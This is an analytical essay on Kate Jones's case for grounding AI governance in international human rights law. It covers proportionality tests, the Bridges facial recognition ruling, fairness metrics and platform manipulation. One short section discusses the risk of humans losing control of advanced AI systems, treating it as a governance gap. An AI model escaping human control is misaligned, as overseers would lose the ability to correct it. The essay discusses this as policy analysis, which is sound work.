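# Kate Jones on grounding AI governance in international human rights law

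## Kate Jones and the law she relies on

Kate Jones is a British international lawyer and former diplomat who has written on how governments and companies should govern artificial intelligence (AI). In *AI governance and human rights*, a research paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Jones (2023) argued that AI governance should start from international human rights law, which consists of the treaties, customary rules and rulings that oblige states to secure specified rights for individuals. On this view, ethical principles can add to that law but cannot replace it.

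### Career and writings

Jones studied law at Oxford, qualified as a solicitor at the firm Norton Rose and spent many years at the UK Foreign Office, serving in London, Geneva and Strasbourg, according to World Politics Review. In Geneva she was Legal Adviser to the UK Mission to the United Nations, according to an undated International Institute of Communications profile, *Kate Jones*. The same profile lists her Strasbourg post as the UK's Deputy Permanent Representative to the Council of Europe, the intergovernmental body behind the European Convention on Human Rights. The UN's main human rights bodies meet in Geneva and the European Court of Human Rights sits in Strasbourg, so she had represented a government in both of the systems she later proposed applying to AI.

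Jones moved from diplomacy into teaching and research. She directed Oxford University's Diplomatic Studies Programme, became an associate fellow in Chatham House's International Law Programme, and worked with the consultancy Oxford Information Labs. She also sat on the advisory board of an AI ethics company, though she is critical of relying on ethics principles alone.

Jones's main works on technology span a little over three years. *Online Disinformation and Political Discourse* (Jones, November 2019) applied human rights law to the manipulation of voters on digital platforms. *Harmonising Artificial Intelligence* (McFadden, Jones and colleagues, December 2021) examined the role of technical standards in the EU's draft AI regulation, and a co-written chapter on internet standards followed in 2022. The Chatham House paper on AI came out on 10 January 2023. Six weeks later Jones made the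 case to a different readership in the Carnegie Council article *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance* (2023), which took up a call by Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach for a "systemic reset" of the field. Her core idea changed little over these years. In 2019 she was already complaining that people were debating which processes to set up for digital platforms without settling which norms those processes should serve.

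She then left research to work with regulators. In April 2023 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which coordinates UK regulators whose work overlaps online, named her as its next chief executive. DRCF (2023) said that she would start on 2 May 2023 and replace Gill Whitehead, who had moved to the communications regulator Ofcom. Jones was still chief executive in November 2026, according to *DRCF*, a trade-press explainer (Rijo, 2026). Chatham House's page for her 2023 paper now lists her as a former associate fellow.

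The forum has four members. The Competition and Markets Authority enforces competition and consumer law, the Financial Conduct Authority supervises financial services, and Ofcom covers broadcasting, telecoms and online safety. The Information Commission, which was the Information Commissioner's Office until 30 September 2026, enforces data protection law. In a letter that DRCF (2026) published on 16 November, signed by all four, the regulators told ministers what they expect of firms that bring personal AI agents to market. Rijo uses the consent banner on a news site to show why the regulators need to coordinate. The banner raises a data protection question, and it also raises a competition question if a dominant platform designs it to steer people's data towards itself and away from rivals.

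Jones wrote all the works above before her appointment, and they express only her own views. The appointment does not show that UK regulators have adopted her argument. The DRCF describes itself as a voluntary forum with no statutory remit, and it does not formally advise or direct its members. In December 2021 a House of Lords committee proposed giving it a legal footing and the power to resolve conflicts between members, but the government refused in March 2022. In 2024 the forum set out its aims as protecting and empowering people online and unlocking economic growth, and it did not frame them in terms of human rights law.

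### The treaties

The modern system begins with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The Declaration is not a treaty and is not binding by itself, but Jones explains that it largely reflects customary international law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as legally required. To that extent, it binds every state.

Two 1966 treaties put the Declaration's rights into binding form. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), which had 172 states parties when Jones wrote in 2019, protects rights including privacy, voting, and freedom of thought, expression and peaceful assembly. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers areas such as work, health and education. In Jones's argument, civil and political rights set out what an AI system must not do to a person, while economic and social rights offer a basis for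 asking who shares in AI's benefits.

Europe also has the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), which sets out rights in similar terms to the ICCPR but differs in how it is enforced. The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, monitors the ICCPR and gives its views on individual complaints. Jones writes that these views are "not legally binding but are to a large degree authoritative". Under the ECHR, the European Court of Human Rights gives judgments, and states have undertaken by treaty to comply when they lose a case. National courts also apply the Convention.

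People with the same legal right can have very different means of enforcing it, depending on where they live. Someone in a Council of Europe state can take a government to a national court and then to the European Court of Human Rights. Someone elsewhere may have only the periodic examinations by UN expert committees and the Universal Periodic Review, in which the UN Human Rights Council reviews the record of every member state. These processes can embarrass a government but cannot compel it to act. Jones's case for human rights law relies a good deal on the courts and remedies that back it, so this part of her case is much stronger in some places than in others.

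### How courts test a restriction

Some rights are absolute, which means that no purpose justifies restricting them. The bans on torture and slavery are familiar examples. Freedom of thought and the freedom to hold opinions are also absolute, and the Human Rights Committee has said that a state cannot suspend freedom of thought even in a public emergency. Most of the rights that come up in daily government, such as privacy, peaceful assembly and freedom of expression, are qualified, which means that a state may restrict them if it can justify doing so. Article 19 of the ICCPR contains both kinds of right, since it gives absolute protection to holding an opinion but only qualified protection to expressing it.

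Jones claims that human rights law can handle conflicts of values because courts and committees decide cases about qualified rights by working through a fixed series of questions. Her 2023 Chatham House paper sets out these questions using Article 21 of the ICCPR, which protects peaceful assembly. The article permits only those restrictions that conform with the law and are "necessary in a democratic society" to protect national security, public safety, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others. The Human Rights Committee first asks whether there has been an interference with the right. If so, it asks whether the interference was lawful, and then whether it was both necessary for one of those aims and proportionate to it.

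Suppose that police film a demonstration and run every face in the crowd through recognition software.

1. *Is there an interference?* Nobody has stopped the march. But if people stay at home because the police will record who came, the scanning burdens the right to assemble, and a tribunal could well find an interference on that ground.
2. *Is it lawful?* The police need a legal basis for the scanning, and the law has to be clear enough to control whose faces they may look for and what they may do with the images. If it is not, the state loses at this point, however useful the software was.
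3. *Is it necessary and proportionate?* The police would have to tie the scanning to a listed aim, most likely public safety. The tribunal would then ask whether something narrower would have served, such as a search for a few named suspects with every other image deleted at once, and whether the gain in safety justified the intrusion on everyone else in the crowd.

A government that restricts assembly has to justify the restriction by one of the aims that the article names. Saving money and administrative convenience are not among them, though both are common reasons for a public body to buy an AI system.

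The third question never arises for an absolute right such as freedom of thought. Once a tribunal finds that a state has interfered with that right, the state cannot justify the interference on grounds of public safety. Cases therefore depend on the first question, what counts as an interference, and there is little law on it. Jones acknowledges in her chapter for Chatham House that the limits of these rights "remain relatively unclear", because lawyers largely took the rights for granted until an online industry of influence grew up. An absolute right with unclear limits may protect people less in practice than a qualified right that courts have applied hundreds of times.

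The test fixes the order of the questions and puts the burden of justification on the state, and decades of rulings show how courts have answered in comparable cases. Courts have also adapted it to new technology. Jones points to the European Court's new criteria for judging intelligence agencies' bulk interception of online communications. But two careful courts could apply the test to the demonstration above and disagree. Jones acknowledged in 2019 that applying existing norms to new contexts is likely to be contested, that settled views take time, and that someone will still have to assess each case. The 2023 paper puts more weight on clarity, calling human rights "relatively clear". The two positions are compatible if human rights law is clearer about which questions to ask than about how to answer them.

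The Strasbourg court also leaves each state some discretion in deciding how to implement a right. European lawyers call this the margin of appreciation, and the preamble to the ECHR now mentions it by name. Its width depends on the right and on how serious the interference is. In Jones's examples, a government has no discretion over torture or slavery, a narrow margin for general bans on protest, and a wider one for penalties on protesters who deliberately disrupt ordinary life.

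Jones adds that the same flexibility has a similar effect in the UN system, but the Human Rights Committee gives governments less leeway than the Strasbourg court does, at least on limits to expression. In its 2011 General Comment on freedom of opinion and expression, the Committee declined to judge such limits by reference to a margin of appreciation and required the state to show the precise nature of the threat it was answering.

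Jones sees the margin as a strength because it lets a universal standard fit different countries. It also means that two European governments could set different rules for the same AI system and both stay within the Convention. A company that sells the system in both countries would then have to comply with both sets of rules.

### What states owe and what companies owe

Human rights treaties bind states, but private companies build most AI systems. Jones said in 2019 that human rights law "does not impose obligations directly on private companies". A 2011 UN document, the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (UN Guiding Principles), connects human rights law to companies. The Human Rights Council endorsed it unanimously.

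Under the UN Guiding Principles, states have a legally binding duty to protect people in their territory against human rights abuse by businesses. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means that they should avoid infringing them and should provide a remedy where they have done harm. This responsibility is not legally binding. The Principles describe it as "a global standard of expected conduct for all business enterprises" that applies regardless of local law or where a company has its headquarters.

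States owe their human rights obligations mainly to people within their own territory or jurisdiction, and lawyers dispute how far they owe anything to people abroad. A company's responsibility extends to everyone its operations affect, in any country. This wider scope suits an AI product with users on several continents much better, but nothing in international law compels the company to fulfil that responsibility.

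If a company's hiring software rejects a woman because of her sex, she cannot bring the company before the Human Rights Committee or the European Court of Human Rights, because both hear complaints only against states. At most, she can complain to them that her government failed to protect her. To pursue the company itself, she needs a national law, such as a ban on employment discrimination, or a complaints process that the company has chosen to set up.

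Jones's later wording can blur the distinction between what human rights law requires of governments and what it requires of companies. The summary of the 2023 paper refers to "responsibilities on companies and organizations to comply", and its chapter on remedies says that human rights law "requires both governments and companies" to provide redress. For companies, she cites the UN Guiding Principles, which are not legally binding, so "requires" is too strong unless a national law imposes the duty.

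## Why human rights law should come before AI ethics principles

Jones sets out her case for putting human rights law first in the third chapter of the 2023 paper. Jones does not number the steps, but the argument rests on five claims:

1. AI ethics principles are too numerous and too elastic to govern by.
2. Human rights law is clearer.
3. It gives courts a method for weighing interests that conflict.
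4. States have already accepted it.
5. Courts and legislators can adapt it to new facts.

Jones concludes that human rights law is a better starting point than ethics principles. An objection can therefore identify a real weakness in the law without undermining her conclusion, if ethics principles have the same weakness.

Jones also thinks that people working on AI have neglected human rights law because of nine "myths", which the chapter lists. Some are that the law is vague, radical or wrong about values, or that ethics already has the answers. Others concern the law's reach, such as the belief that it matters only to governments. The rest are business worries about innovation, legal fees and lawsuits. On lawsuits, she replies that a company that breaks a legal rule is liable whether or not it has thought about human rights beforehand. On innovation, she argues that shared minimum standards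 stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones, though she gives no figures for what such standards cost.

### Too many principles, with too many meanings

When Jones wrote her paper, the research organisation AlgorithmWatch had listed more than 165 sets of AI ethics guidelines. She argues that companies could not tell which to meet and individuals did not know what standards to expect. She quotes Philip Alston, who as UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty complained that "as long as you are focused on ethics, it's mine against yours". A company can pick the guidelines that suit it, and no court will award a remedy to someone harmed when it breaches them.

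Jones's figures on neglect date from 2020 to 2022, so they are now dated. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, reviewed 36 prominent sets of principles and found that 23 mentioned international human rights and five used them as a framework. Jones puts those five at around 15 per cent of the sets that mention human rights, but five out of 23 is 22 per cent; her figure fits five out of all 36. At the 2022 FAccT conference, a large academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, only three of more than 180 accepted papers referred to human rights in their abstracts. At RightsCon, a conference on technology and human rights held the same year, only 11 per cent of attendees came from the private sector and 4 per cent from government.

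These counts show that drafters and researchers seldom used human rights law, but not that the principles were worse for it. A set of principles can protect privacy without citing a treaty, and 35 of the 36 sets that Fjeld and colleagues reviewed included a commitment to privacy. Jones replies that the sets agree mostly on headings. Many promise transparency or an end to bias, but those words mean different things in different sets.

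The philosopher Cansu Canca, who founded the AI Ethics Lab, argues in *AI & Global Governance* (2019) that ethics and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights agree as long as both stay general, and that the hard questions start when the values they list conflict. If so, the wording of human rights is elastic too, but human rights law also has courts and committees with authority to settle what the words mean.

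Jones's comparison with the 1940s is more persuasive than her counts. Support for human rights was then broad and vague, much like support for AI ethics in 2023, and governments had to negotiate and compromise for years to agree on texts. She sees no evidence that a universal agreement on AI ethics would be easier to reach.

### Is the law clearer? The case of discrimination

Discrimination is a good test of the claim that human rights law is clear, because courts have been deciding discrimination cases for decades. Direct discrimination means treating people differently on a prohibited ground such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts a protected group at a disadvantage and has no objective justification.

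One of Jones's examples is an algorithm that US hospitals used to decide which patients to refer to specialised care programmes. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 that it referred black patients less often than white patients. The algorithm used each patient's predicted future care costs as a proxy for illness. It based its predictions on past costs for people in similar situations, and less money had historically been spent on caring for black patients. If two patients were equally ill, but past care had cost $8,000 a year for people like the first and $5,000 for people like the second, the algorithm would rank the first patient as sicker.

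An algorithm can produce this result without any data on race, so direct discrimination would be hard to prove, but indirect discrimination fits well. The hospitals applied one rule to everyone, the rule disadvantaged a protected group, and a court applying the definition above would ask them to justify it. They could answer that cost data are plentiful and consistent. The court would then ask whether they could have measured illness more directly, and if they could, the justification looks weak. An ethics code that requires hospitals to be fair doesn't set out these questions, so on these facts Jones is right.

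Human rights law is less helpful for choosing between statistical definitions of fairness. Jones cites a 2016 finding that software for predicting reoffending often overstated the risk posed by black defendants and understated the risk posed by white ones. An invented example shows why this kind of complaint is hard to resolve. Groups A and B each have 100 people, and 50 people in A and 20 in B will reoffend.

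| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People the software flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who do reoffend | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Share of all reoffenders it catches | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| People it flags wrongly, out of those who would not reoffend | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The same share of flagged people reoffend in both groups, and the software catches the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet people in group A who would never reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged as those in the other group. When two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect predictor can equalise all three percentages. Under equality law, a court can ask whether the gap is a disadvantage and whether the operator can justify it, but the definition of indirect discrimination does not specify which percentage a developer should equalise.

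In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue that the tests in EU non-discrimination law are hard to turn into software because they depend on context. Jones cites their work and accepts that courts may have to take more account of statistics and adopt more standard thresholds. In her Carnegie Council article, she presents context as an advantage, saying that AI ethicists have struggled with fairness partly because they overlooked how judges approach it case by case. That is a reasonable answer to a philosopher looking for a single definition, but it is less useful to an engineer who has to set a threshold before release, when no court has yet ruled on comparable software.

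Equality law also covers only certain characteristics. Jones imagines a travel insurer that doubles its premiums for customers who have opted out of marketing messages. The pricing may be arbitrary, but it does not discriminate on a protected ground, so she would look instead to standards of fair process in decision-making. Global Partners Digital's *What would a human rights-based approach to AI governance look like?* (2023) also recommends building AI policy on human rights law, but acknowledges that the law's protections are often broadly worded and difficult to interpret for new technologies.

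### Can the law weigh rights against each other?

Canca's main objection is that human rights give no guidance when they conflict. Her example is AI that diagnoses disease. Better diagnosis serves the right to life, but building the tool requires patients' data, which burdens the right to privacy. The conflict disappears if engineers can protect the data by technical means. But if they can't, and people will die because of the delay, the Universal Declaration leaves the decision-maker at what Canca calls "a dead end". Ethical theory at least offers a way to continue. A utilitarian would look for the option that does the least harm overall, and a Kantian would work out what privacy requires once names are removed from the data.

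Jones calls such objections "largely unfounded" and points to the test of necessity and proportionality. She relies on treaties and the rulings made under them, while Canca is criticising the Declaration, which has only a general clause on limits, in Article 29, and no procedure for applying it. Canca anticipates the appeal to binding law and says that national laws bring in interpretations that are no longer universal. This is a fair criticism of any argument that relies on both the Declaration's worldwide support and the courts' precision, because the most detailed rulings come from national and regional courts. But it does not show that the law cannot weigh competing interests, since judges do so regularly and did so in a 2020 case about AI.

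### The Bridges case

South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 public events between May 2017 and April 2019. Cameras filmed passers-by, and software measured each face and compared it with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. If the similarity score passed a set threshold, the software alerted an officer, who checked the images before anyone intervened. If there was no match, the software deleted the face data immediately. The police may have scanned around 500,000 faces, nearly all belonging to people they had no interest in.

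Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had filmed him twice in Cardiff, in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. The first deployment produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and led to two arrests. The second produced one correct match and no arrests. Bridges argued that the police had breached his right to private life under Article 8 of the ECHR, as well as data protection and equality law. A lower court rejected the whole claim in 2019. He appealed on five grounds, and the Court of Appeal unanimously upheld three in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

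| Bridges's complaint | Result | Reason given by the Court of Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| The interference with his privacy was not "in accordance with the law" | Won | No clear guidance set out where police could use the system or whom they could put on a watchlist |
| The interference was disproportionate | Lost | The potential benefits were great and the impact on Bridges was minor |
| The police's data protection impact assessment was inadequate | Won | The police had written it on the basis that they were not infringing Article 8 |
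| The lower court should have ruled on the police's policy document for sensitive data | Lost | Both deployments took place before the relevant Act came into force |
| The police had neglected their equality duty | Won | They had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex |

Jones summarises the case too broadly in saying that the police had no "proper basis in law" for using the technology. By the time of the appeal, both sides accepted that the police had the power to use it, and the judges objected to how much discretion the rules left to individual officers. The police could address that objection with tighter rules. The court noted that there was no clear evidence that the software was biased, but the police lost on that point because they had not made proper enquiries. The ruling on the impact assessment also supports Jones's view that ignoring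 human rights does not make an organisation legally safer.

The barrister Tomlinson (2020) called *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* the first successful legal challenge to facial recognition technology. The case answers Canca's claim of a dead end, because the judges decided a conflict between privacy and public safety. But Bridges won because the police lacked clear rules and proper checks, and he lost his argument about the balance between privacy and safety. That balance depended on which effects the judges counted. Bridges wanted them to count the cumulative interference with everyone whose face the police had scanned, but they weighed only the impact on him. A utilitarian would have started, as Bridges did, with everyone affected by the half-million scans.

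In her Carnegie Council article, Jones argues that police may not use facial recognition to amass data on people's movements, but may use a system that avoids or minimises such collection and serves public safety. *Bridges* is consistent with this position, and South Wales Police later resumed using the technology for some purposes.

More than six years after the ruling, the UK government is still preparing a dedicated statute. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, says that the government "intends to introduce" specific powers and duties for users of the technology, along with a new independent oversight body. These would be introduced through the proposed Police Reform Bill, which would apply in England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).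 The UK's commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras supported the plan but said that lawmakers must define the safeguards. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reported in June that digital rights groups had already sent the Home Office a list of the protections they considered the minimum.

### What states have accepted

Jones claims that human rights law is more widely accepted internationally than any other system of values. Every state has joined at least some of the core treaties. She also argues that governments should use the norms they have because relations between the major powers are so poor that they are unlikely to agree on new ones.

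She also concedes that the universality of human rights is "increasingly contested", and cites a 2022 Chinese position paper as an example of waning commitment. China is a difficult case for her argument because she describes it as a leading developer and exporter of AI, and gives its surveillance of the Uyghur minority as an example of AI used for repression. When she wrote, China had signed but not ratified the ICCPR.

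Some of her own evidence that human rights have been neglected also weakens this claim. Global Partners Digital and a Stanford University policy centre reviewed the national AI strategies published by the start of 2020. Only those of European states and India mentioned human rights, most of them in passing, and none from East or South East Asia did. Governments that had joined the human rights treaties evidently did not think of them as rules for AI.

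Jones's comparison still holds, because no set of AI ethics principles legally binds nearly as many states as human rights treaties do. But joining a treaty does not commit a government to her view of what the treaty requires of an algorithm. States' acceptance of the treaties gives negotiators a common vocabulary and gives critics a promise to hold governments to, though it does not settle how a government should regulate a particular system.

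### Adapting the law, and where ethics comes in

The European Court of Human Rights has treated the ECHR as a "living instrument" since 1978, interpreting it in the light of present-day conditions. Jones expects human rights law to adapt to AI in the same way. For example, human rights lawyers do not usually list explainability as a right, but she thinks courts could find it in existing duties to give people reasons for decisions and a chance to contest them. She would rather develop existing rights than replace them with new constructs such as group privacy.

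Jones admits that this approach is slow. The UK still has no dedicated statute more than nine years after South Wales Police began its trial, and AI systems change many times in such a period.

This is one reason Jones limits her claim. Human rights are "necessary but not sufficient" for governing AI, and they may not currently address every harm that AI causes. They are a baseline to which legislators can add new rights and companies can add ethical commitments. Ethics is also useful for identifying problems that no rule yet covers. But she rules out using ethics as a substitute for human rights law, or adopting ethical standards that compete with it. A hospital could therefore promise patients more privacy than the law requires, but could not use its ethics code to justify giving them less.

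Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, examined the main criticisms of this approach in *Beyond a Human Rights-Based Approach to AI Governance* (2020). Critics say that human rights are too Western, too individualistic, too narrow in scope and too abstract to guide AI policy. Smuha argues that none of these criticisms justifies abandoning the approach, but that it will fall short unless legislators turn the rights into concrete rules where needed and governments strengthen enforcement. *Bridges* gives the charge of individualism some support, because the judges weighed the benefits of the whole scheme against its effect on one man. The delay in legislating since the case supports Smuha's point about concrete rules.

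### Loss of control over advanced AI

In her paper, Jones does not discuss the risk that people might lose control of advanced AI systems. She comes closest when she writes about systems that improve themselves. She says that rules can still constrain such systems, and that self-improvement makes a system's consequences hard to predict, so companies should keep reviewing their systems after release.

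Other human rights writers have disagreed about how much attention the risk deserves. The Institute for Human Rights and Business took it fairly seriously in *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?* (2023), noting that some scientists rank uncontrolled advances in AI alongside or above nuclear war, and calling for human rights to be central to the response. Two months later, Global Partners Digital described talk of human extinction as "apocalyptic" and the technology behind it as speculative, and concentrated on present harms. Nolan and Maryam, who work on algorithmic accountability at Amnesty International, warned that discussion of AI safety must not come at the expense of accountability for actual harm.

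In *AI and Fundamental Rights*, the legal scholar Roger Brownsword associates "catastrophic" uses of AI with damage to the basic conditions for human existence and agency. Nobody could exercise any right without those conditions, so protecting them would come before balancing one right against another.

Lawyers can also start from the right to life, because states have a duty to protect people from foreseeable threats to their lives. But the features of human rights law that Jones values most are poorly suited to the risk that people permanently lose control of an AI system. Courts usually examine an interference that has already happened to an identifiable person and then order redress, which would come too late if people could not regain control.

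## Freedom of thought and privacy: limits on manipulation by platforms and AI

In her 2019 paper on online disinformation, Jones argued that most of the harm came from the techniques that campaigners and platforms use to influence people, so freedom of thought was at stake as well as freedom of expression. Public debate at the time focused on false stories and how to correct or remove them. In 2023 she extended her argument to AI that reads or imitates emotion.

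### Techniques and content

Jones defines disinformation as "false or manipulated information that is knowingly shared to cause harm". This excludes misinformation, such as a false rumour repeated in good faith. It also excludes true information, although Jones thinks a campaigner can do as much damage by publishing private material or taking a remark out of context. She cites evidence that a message spreads if it provokes emotion, has a powerful image, tells a strong story and keeps reappearing, and that its accuracy matters much less.

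Her main example is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that posed as Americans on social media around the 2016 presidential election. Facebook estimated that the agency's posts reached 126 million users. On Twitter, about 109 of the agency's accounts pretended to be news organisations. One image showed Donald Trump and Mike Pence with the slogan "Like for Jesus Team", above a darker picture of Hillary Clinton and Tim Kaine with devil's horns. New Knowledge, a firm that studied the campaign for a US Senate committee, found that the material was not always false and the vast majority was not hate speech.

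Fact-checkers would have found little to correct in that image of Clinton with horns, and an American who posted it under their own name would have been exercising freedom of expression. But the agency hid who was speaking and faked popular support. Jones therefore asks states to consider restricting bots, trolls and part-automated accounts, which amplify a message without adding to its content. Separating the technique from the message is easy with a fake account but much harder with an emotional image like this one, which is both. The audience figures also don't show how many of the people who saw the posts changed their minds.

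Campaigners in democracies used similar tactics. In Chatham House's *Persuasion or Manipulation?* (2021), Jones noted that Twitter had removed 259 accounts that it said Spain's conservative Partido Popular was using to falsely boost public sentiment. Facebook had taken down a network that it linked to people in the French military.

### What freedom of thought forbids

Freedom of thought and the freedom to hold opinions are absolute, but few people have brought complaints about either. By 2019 the Human Rights Committee had found a violation in only one individual case, Yong-Joo Kang's challenge to a South Korean system that offered political prisoners incentives to change their beliefs. Jones notes that even in that case, the Committee's wording suggests it was thinking more about the expression of belief than about belief itself.

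Jones therefore reasons from more general material. The Committee's 2011 General Comment prohibits any effort to coerce people into holding or not holding an opinion. It also requires states to protect people from private bodies, as far as the right can apply between private parties. She concludes from this and from legal scholarship that, at a minimum, nobody may manipulate a person's opinions without their knowledge or influence them against their will. People may also keep their thoughts private, and nobody may penalise them for what they think.

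She then applies this minimum to how platforms work. Most earn their money from advertising, so they want users to stay as long as possible, and their algorithms favour posts that provoke anger and other strong emotions. Users may think the selection is neutral. In a 2018 survey that Jones cites, 62 per cent of people did not realise that social media can affect the news they see. She concludes that platforms exploiting people's biases in this way "may be breaching" freedom of thought. The UK banned subliminal advertising in broadcasting in 1990, and she wants states to consider similar limits on online techniques proven to manipulate people. A more radical option would be to move political and personal content onto separate platforms.

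Jones is right to say only "may". If a tribunal held that ranking posts by emotional power interferes with an absolute right, it could not make an exception for good causes such as famine relief, whose appeals also spread by arousing emotion. That gives judges a reason to define interference narrowly.

### Advertising and search results

Jones accepts that people constantly meet attempts to influence them, and that exposure to many influences is part of being free. Her minimum standard has to separate these influences from manipulation, but it is unclear how much a person must know for an influence to be acceptable. Someone watching a car advert knows that a company wants to sell a car, but probably does not notice how the music affects them. The advert is acceptable if viewers only need to know about the attempt. If they must also understand how the persuasion works, almost all advertising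 breaches an absolute right, which Jones is very unlikely to intend.

Search engine users are in a worse position, because they tend to take a ranking as a judgement of relevance. Jones cites a 2015 study in which Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson randomly assigned undecided voters to search results that favoured one candidate, the other or neither. They compared the voters' preferences before and after the search and found that biased rankings could shift those preferences by 20 per cent or more.

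That percentage is easy to misread. In later papers, Epstein's team defines its main measure as the percentage rise in the number of people who prefer the favoured candidate. If 100 undecided voters are initially split 50–50, a result of 20 per cent means that the favoured candidate now has 60 supporters and the rival has 40. On balance, ten people have switched, giving the favoured candidate a 20-vote lead.

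Repeated exposure seems to strengthen the effect. In an experiment in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (2025), the measure rose from 14.3 per cent after one biased search to 22.6 per cent after three. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* (2024) tested the order of YouTube videos, and the measure reached 51.5 per cent. Epstein co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent checks on his earlier work. The experimenters also controlled what participants saw about the candidates, while voters in a real campaign have other sources of information.

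*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a later replication, reports an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans. The 8.6 per cent of participants who recognised the bias shifted their opinions further, on average, than the others did. This is awkward for Jones, who repeatedly asks platforms for more transparency, because disclosure will not protect people who can see an influence and still give way to it. The finding is not conclusive, since the people who noticed the bias were not a random group and may have read the search results more closely.

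### AI that reads or simulates emotion

In her 2023 chapter for Chatham House, Jones discusses "empathic AI", which measures emotion from people's faces, voices and behaviour, or imitates emotion to win their empathy. She sees some uses as helpful, such as detecting drowsy drivers, but worries about surveillance and manipulation. For example, a careers program might sound warm and encouraging while narrowing a teenager's choices. Scientists also do not agree on what emotions are, as Microsoft noted when it announced in 2022 that it would withdraw emotion recognition from its facial recognition services.

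Regulators usually approach such systems through data protection law. Jones thinks this deals with surveillance but misses manipulation that uses no personal data. Her examples include billboards that adapt their adverts to the reactions of passers-by, and bots that mirror the emotions of unnamed users. The billboard is a doubtful example if it films faces, because the judges in the *Bridges* case treated facial scanning as an interference with privacy even though the software immediately deleted the data of anyone it did not match.

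Jones had already made a simpler and stronger version of her point in *Mental Autonomy Must be Preserved as Tech Advances* (2020), which says that campaigners can manipulate political thinking without personally targeted messages. A party can show every voter the same frightening video, and a chatbot can give everyone the same slanted answer, without data about any of them.

Recent evidence on AI persuasion supports Jones. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 AI models. Training and prompting the models to persuade increased their persuasiveness more than tailoring arguments to the individual did, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A regulator could therefore enforce every rule on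 personal data and leave most of that persuasive power untouched.

### Micro-targeting and group privacy

Privacy still matters in Jones's account because campaigners use personal data to work out which message will influence each voter. In the 2019 paper, Jones says the right to privacy must at least let people withhold personal information and opt out of profiling and the trade in their data. The UK's data protection regulator had found that all the major parties were building profiles of individual voters without explaining what data they gathered or how they would use it. Voters who see only the messages chosen for them may not realise they are missing the rest of the campaign.

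Jones also thinks companies abuse two of the legal grounds for processing data in the EU. Consent often means clicking a cookie banner to get into a website, and many companies assume any commercial purpose counts as a "legitimate interest". She suggests that political parties should arguably not use personal data for micro-targeted persuasion at all. The EU's later regulation on political advertising is weaker. It allows online targeting with personal data if the person explicitly consents to that use, but bans profiling based on sensitive data such as ethnicity or religion.

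Some policymakers and academics want to add a group right to privacy, or to replace the individual right with one, because AI is used to sort people into groups and infer things about every member, including people who never supplied any data. Jones argues that the individual right can evolve, and that bans on discrimination and rules on fair process already protect groups. Impact assessments can also cover everyone affected by a system, including people who never complain. She would consider letting groups enforce rights together, but thinks it rash to set aside years of case law for a new concept that might displace individual rights.

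Her reply works well against an insurer or an employer, whose decisions people can challenge, but it is less convincing about persuasion. Suppose a campaign's software predicts that people on certain streets fear burglary, and the campaign sends every household there the same alarming leaflet. The residents share no protected characteristic and nobody has made a decision about them, so neither discrimination law nor fair process helps. Under Jones's theory, they would have to rely on freedom of thought.

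### Who sets the limits on content

Freedom of expression covers untrue statements, and Jones argues that a law simply prohibiting disinformation would fail the ICCPR's test for restrictions. But in *Protecting Freedom of Speech Against Information Manipulation* (2022), an interview with EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation, she said that freedom of expression "doesn't protect techniques of manipulation". She compared such techniques to the misrepresentation that nullifies a contract.

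In the same interview she defended the EU's sanctions against the Russian broadcaster RT. Those sanctions ban an outlet and everything it broadcasts, which goes well beyond restricting manipulative techniques. She justified them under the ordinary test for limiting a qualified right, citing the aims of national security and public order, and freedom of thought adds little to that justification.

Jones wants governments, rather than companies with commercial interests, to set the limits for everyday moderation, based on human rights law. The rules should forbid the largest platforms from removing legitimate political speech, such as criticism of the government, and require them to remove incitement to violence. The rules should not encourage platforms to remove posts in doubtful cases. Smaller platforms could keep their own house rules, as private clubs do.

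Jones is less consistent about whether the largest platforms may be stricter than the law. In one chapter she writes that their standards "should be no more restrictive than human rights law entails". In the next she writes that freedom of expression does not prevent platforms from refusing to host lawful speech, and she attributes the opposing view only to "some".

One objection is that human rights law was written for states and fits private moderators badly. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has warned that platforms could use the language of human rights to legitimise decisions that the law does not settle. A state may restrict expression to protect public order or public morals, and Jones concedes that companies are poorly placed to judge either. Moderators also have to work much faster than any court applying a proportionality test. In 2019 Facebook received about 2 million reports a day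 and had 15,000 reviewers, or about 133 reports a day for each reviewer.

The law also varies. The Human Rights Committee considers laws against denying atrocities incompatible with the ICCPR unless they are tied to incitement to imminent harm, while the European Court of Human Rights has upheld bans on Holocaust denial. A platform that deletes Holocaust denial worldwide is therefore stricter than the Committee would allow a state to be, but consistent with the European Court's rulings. Requiring the platform to follow human rights law does not settle which of the two standards it should apply.

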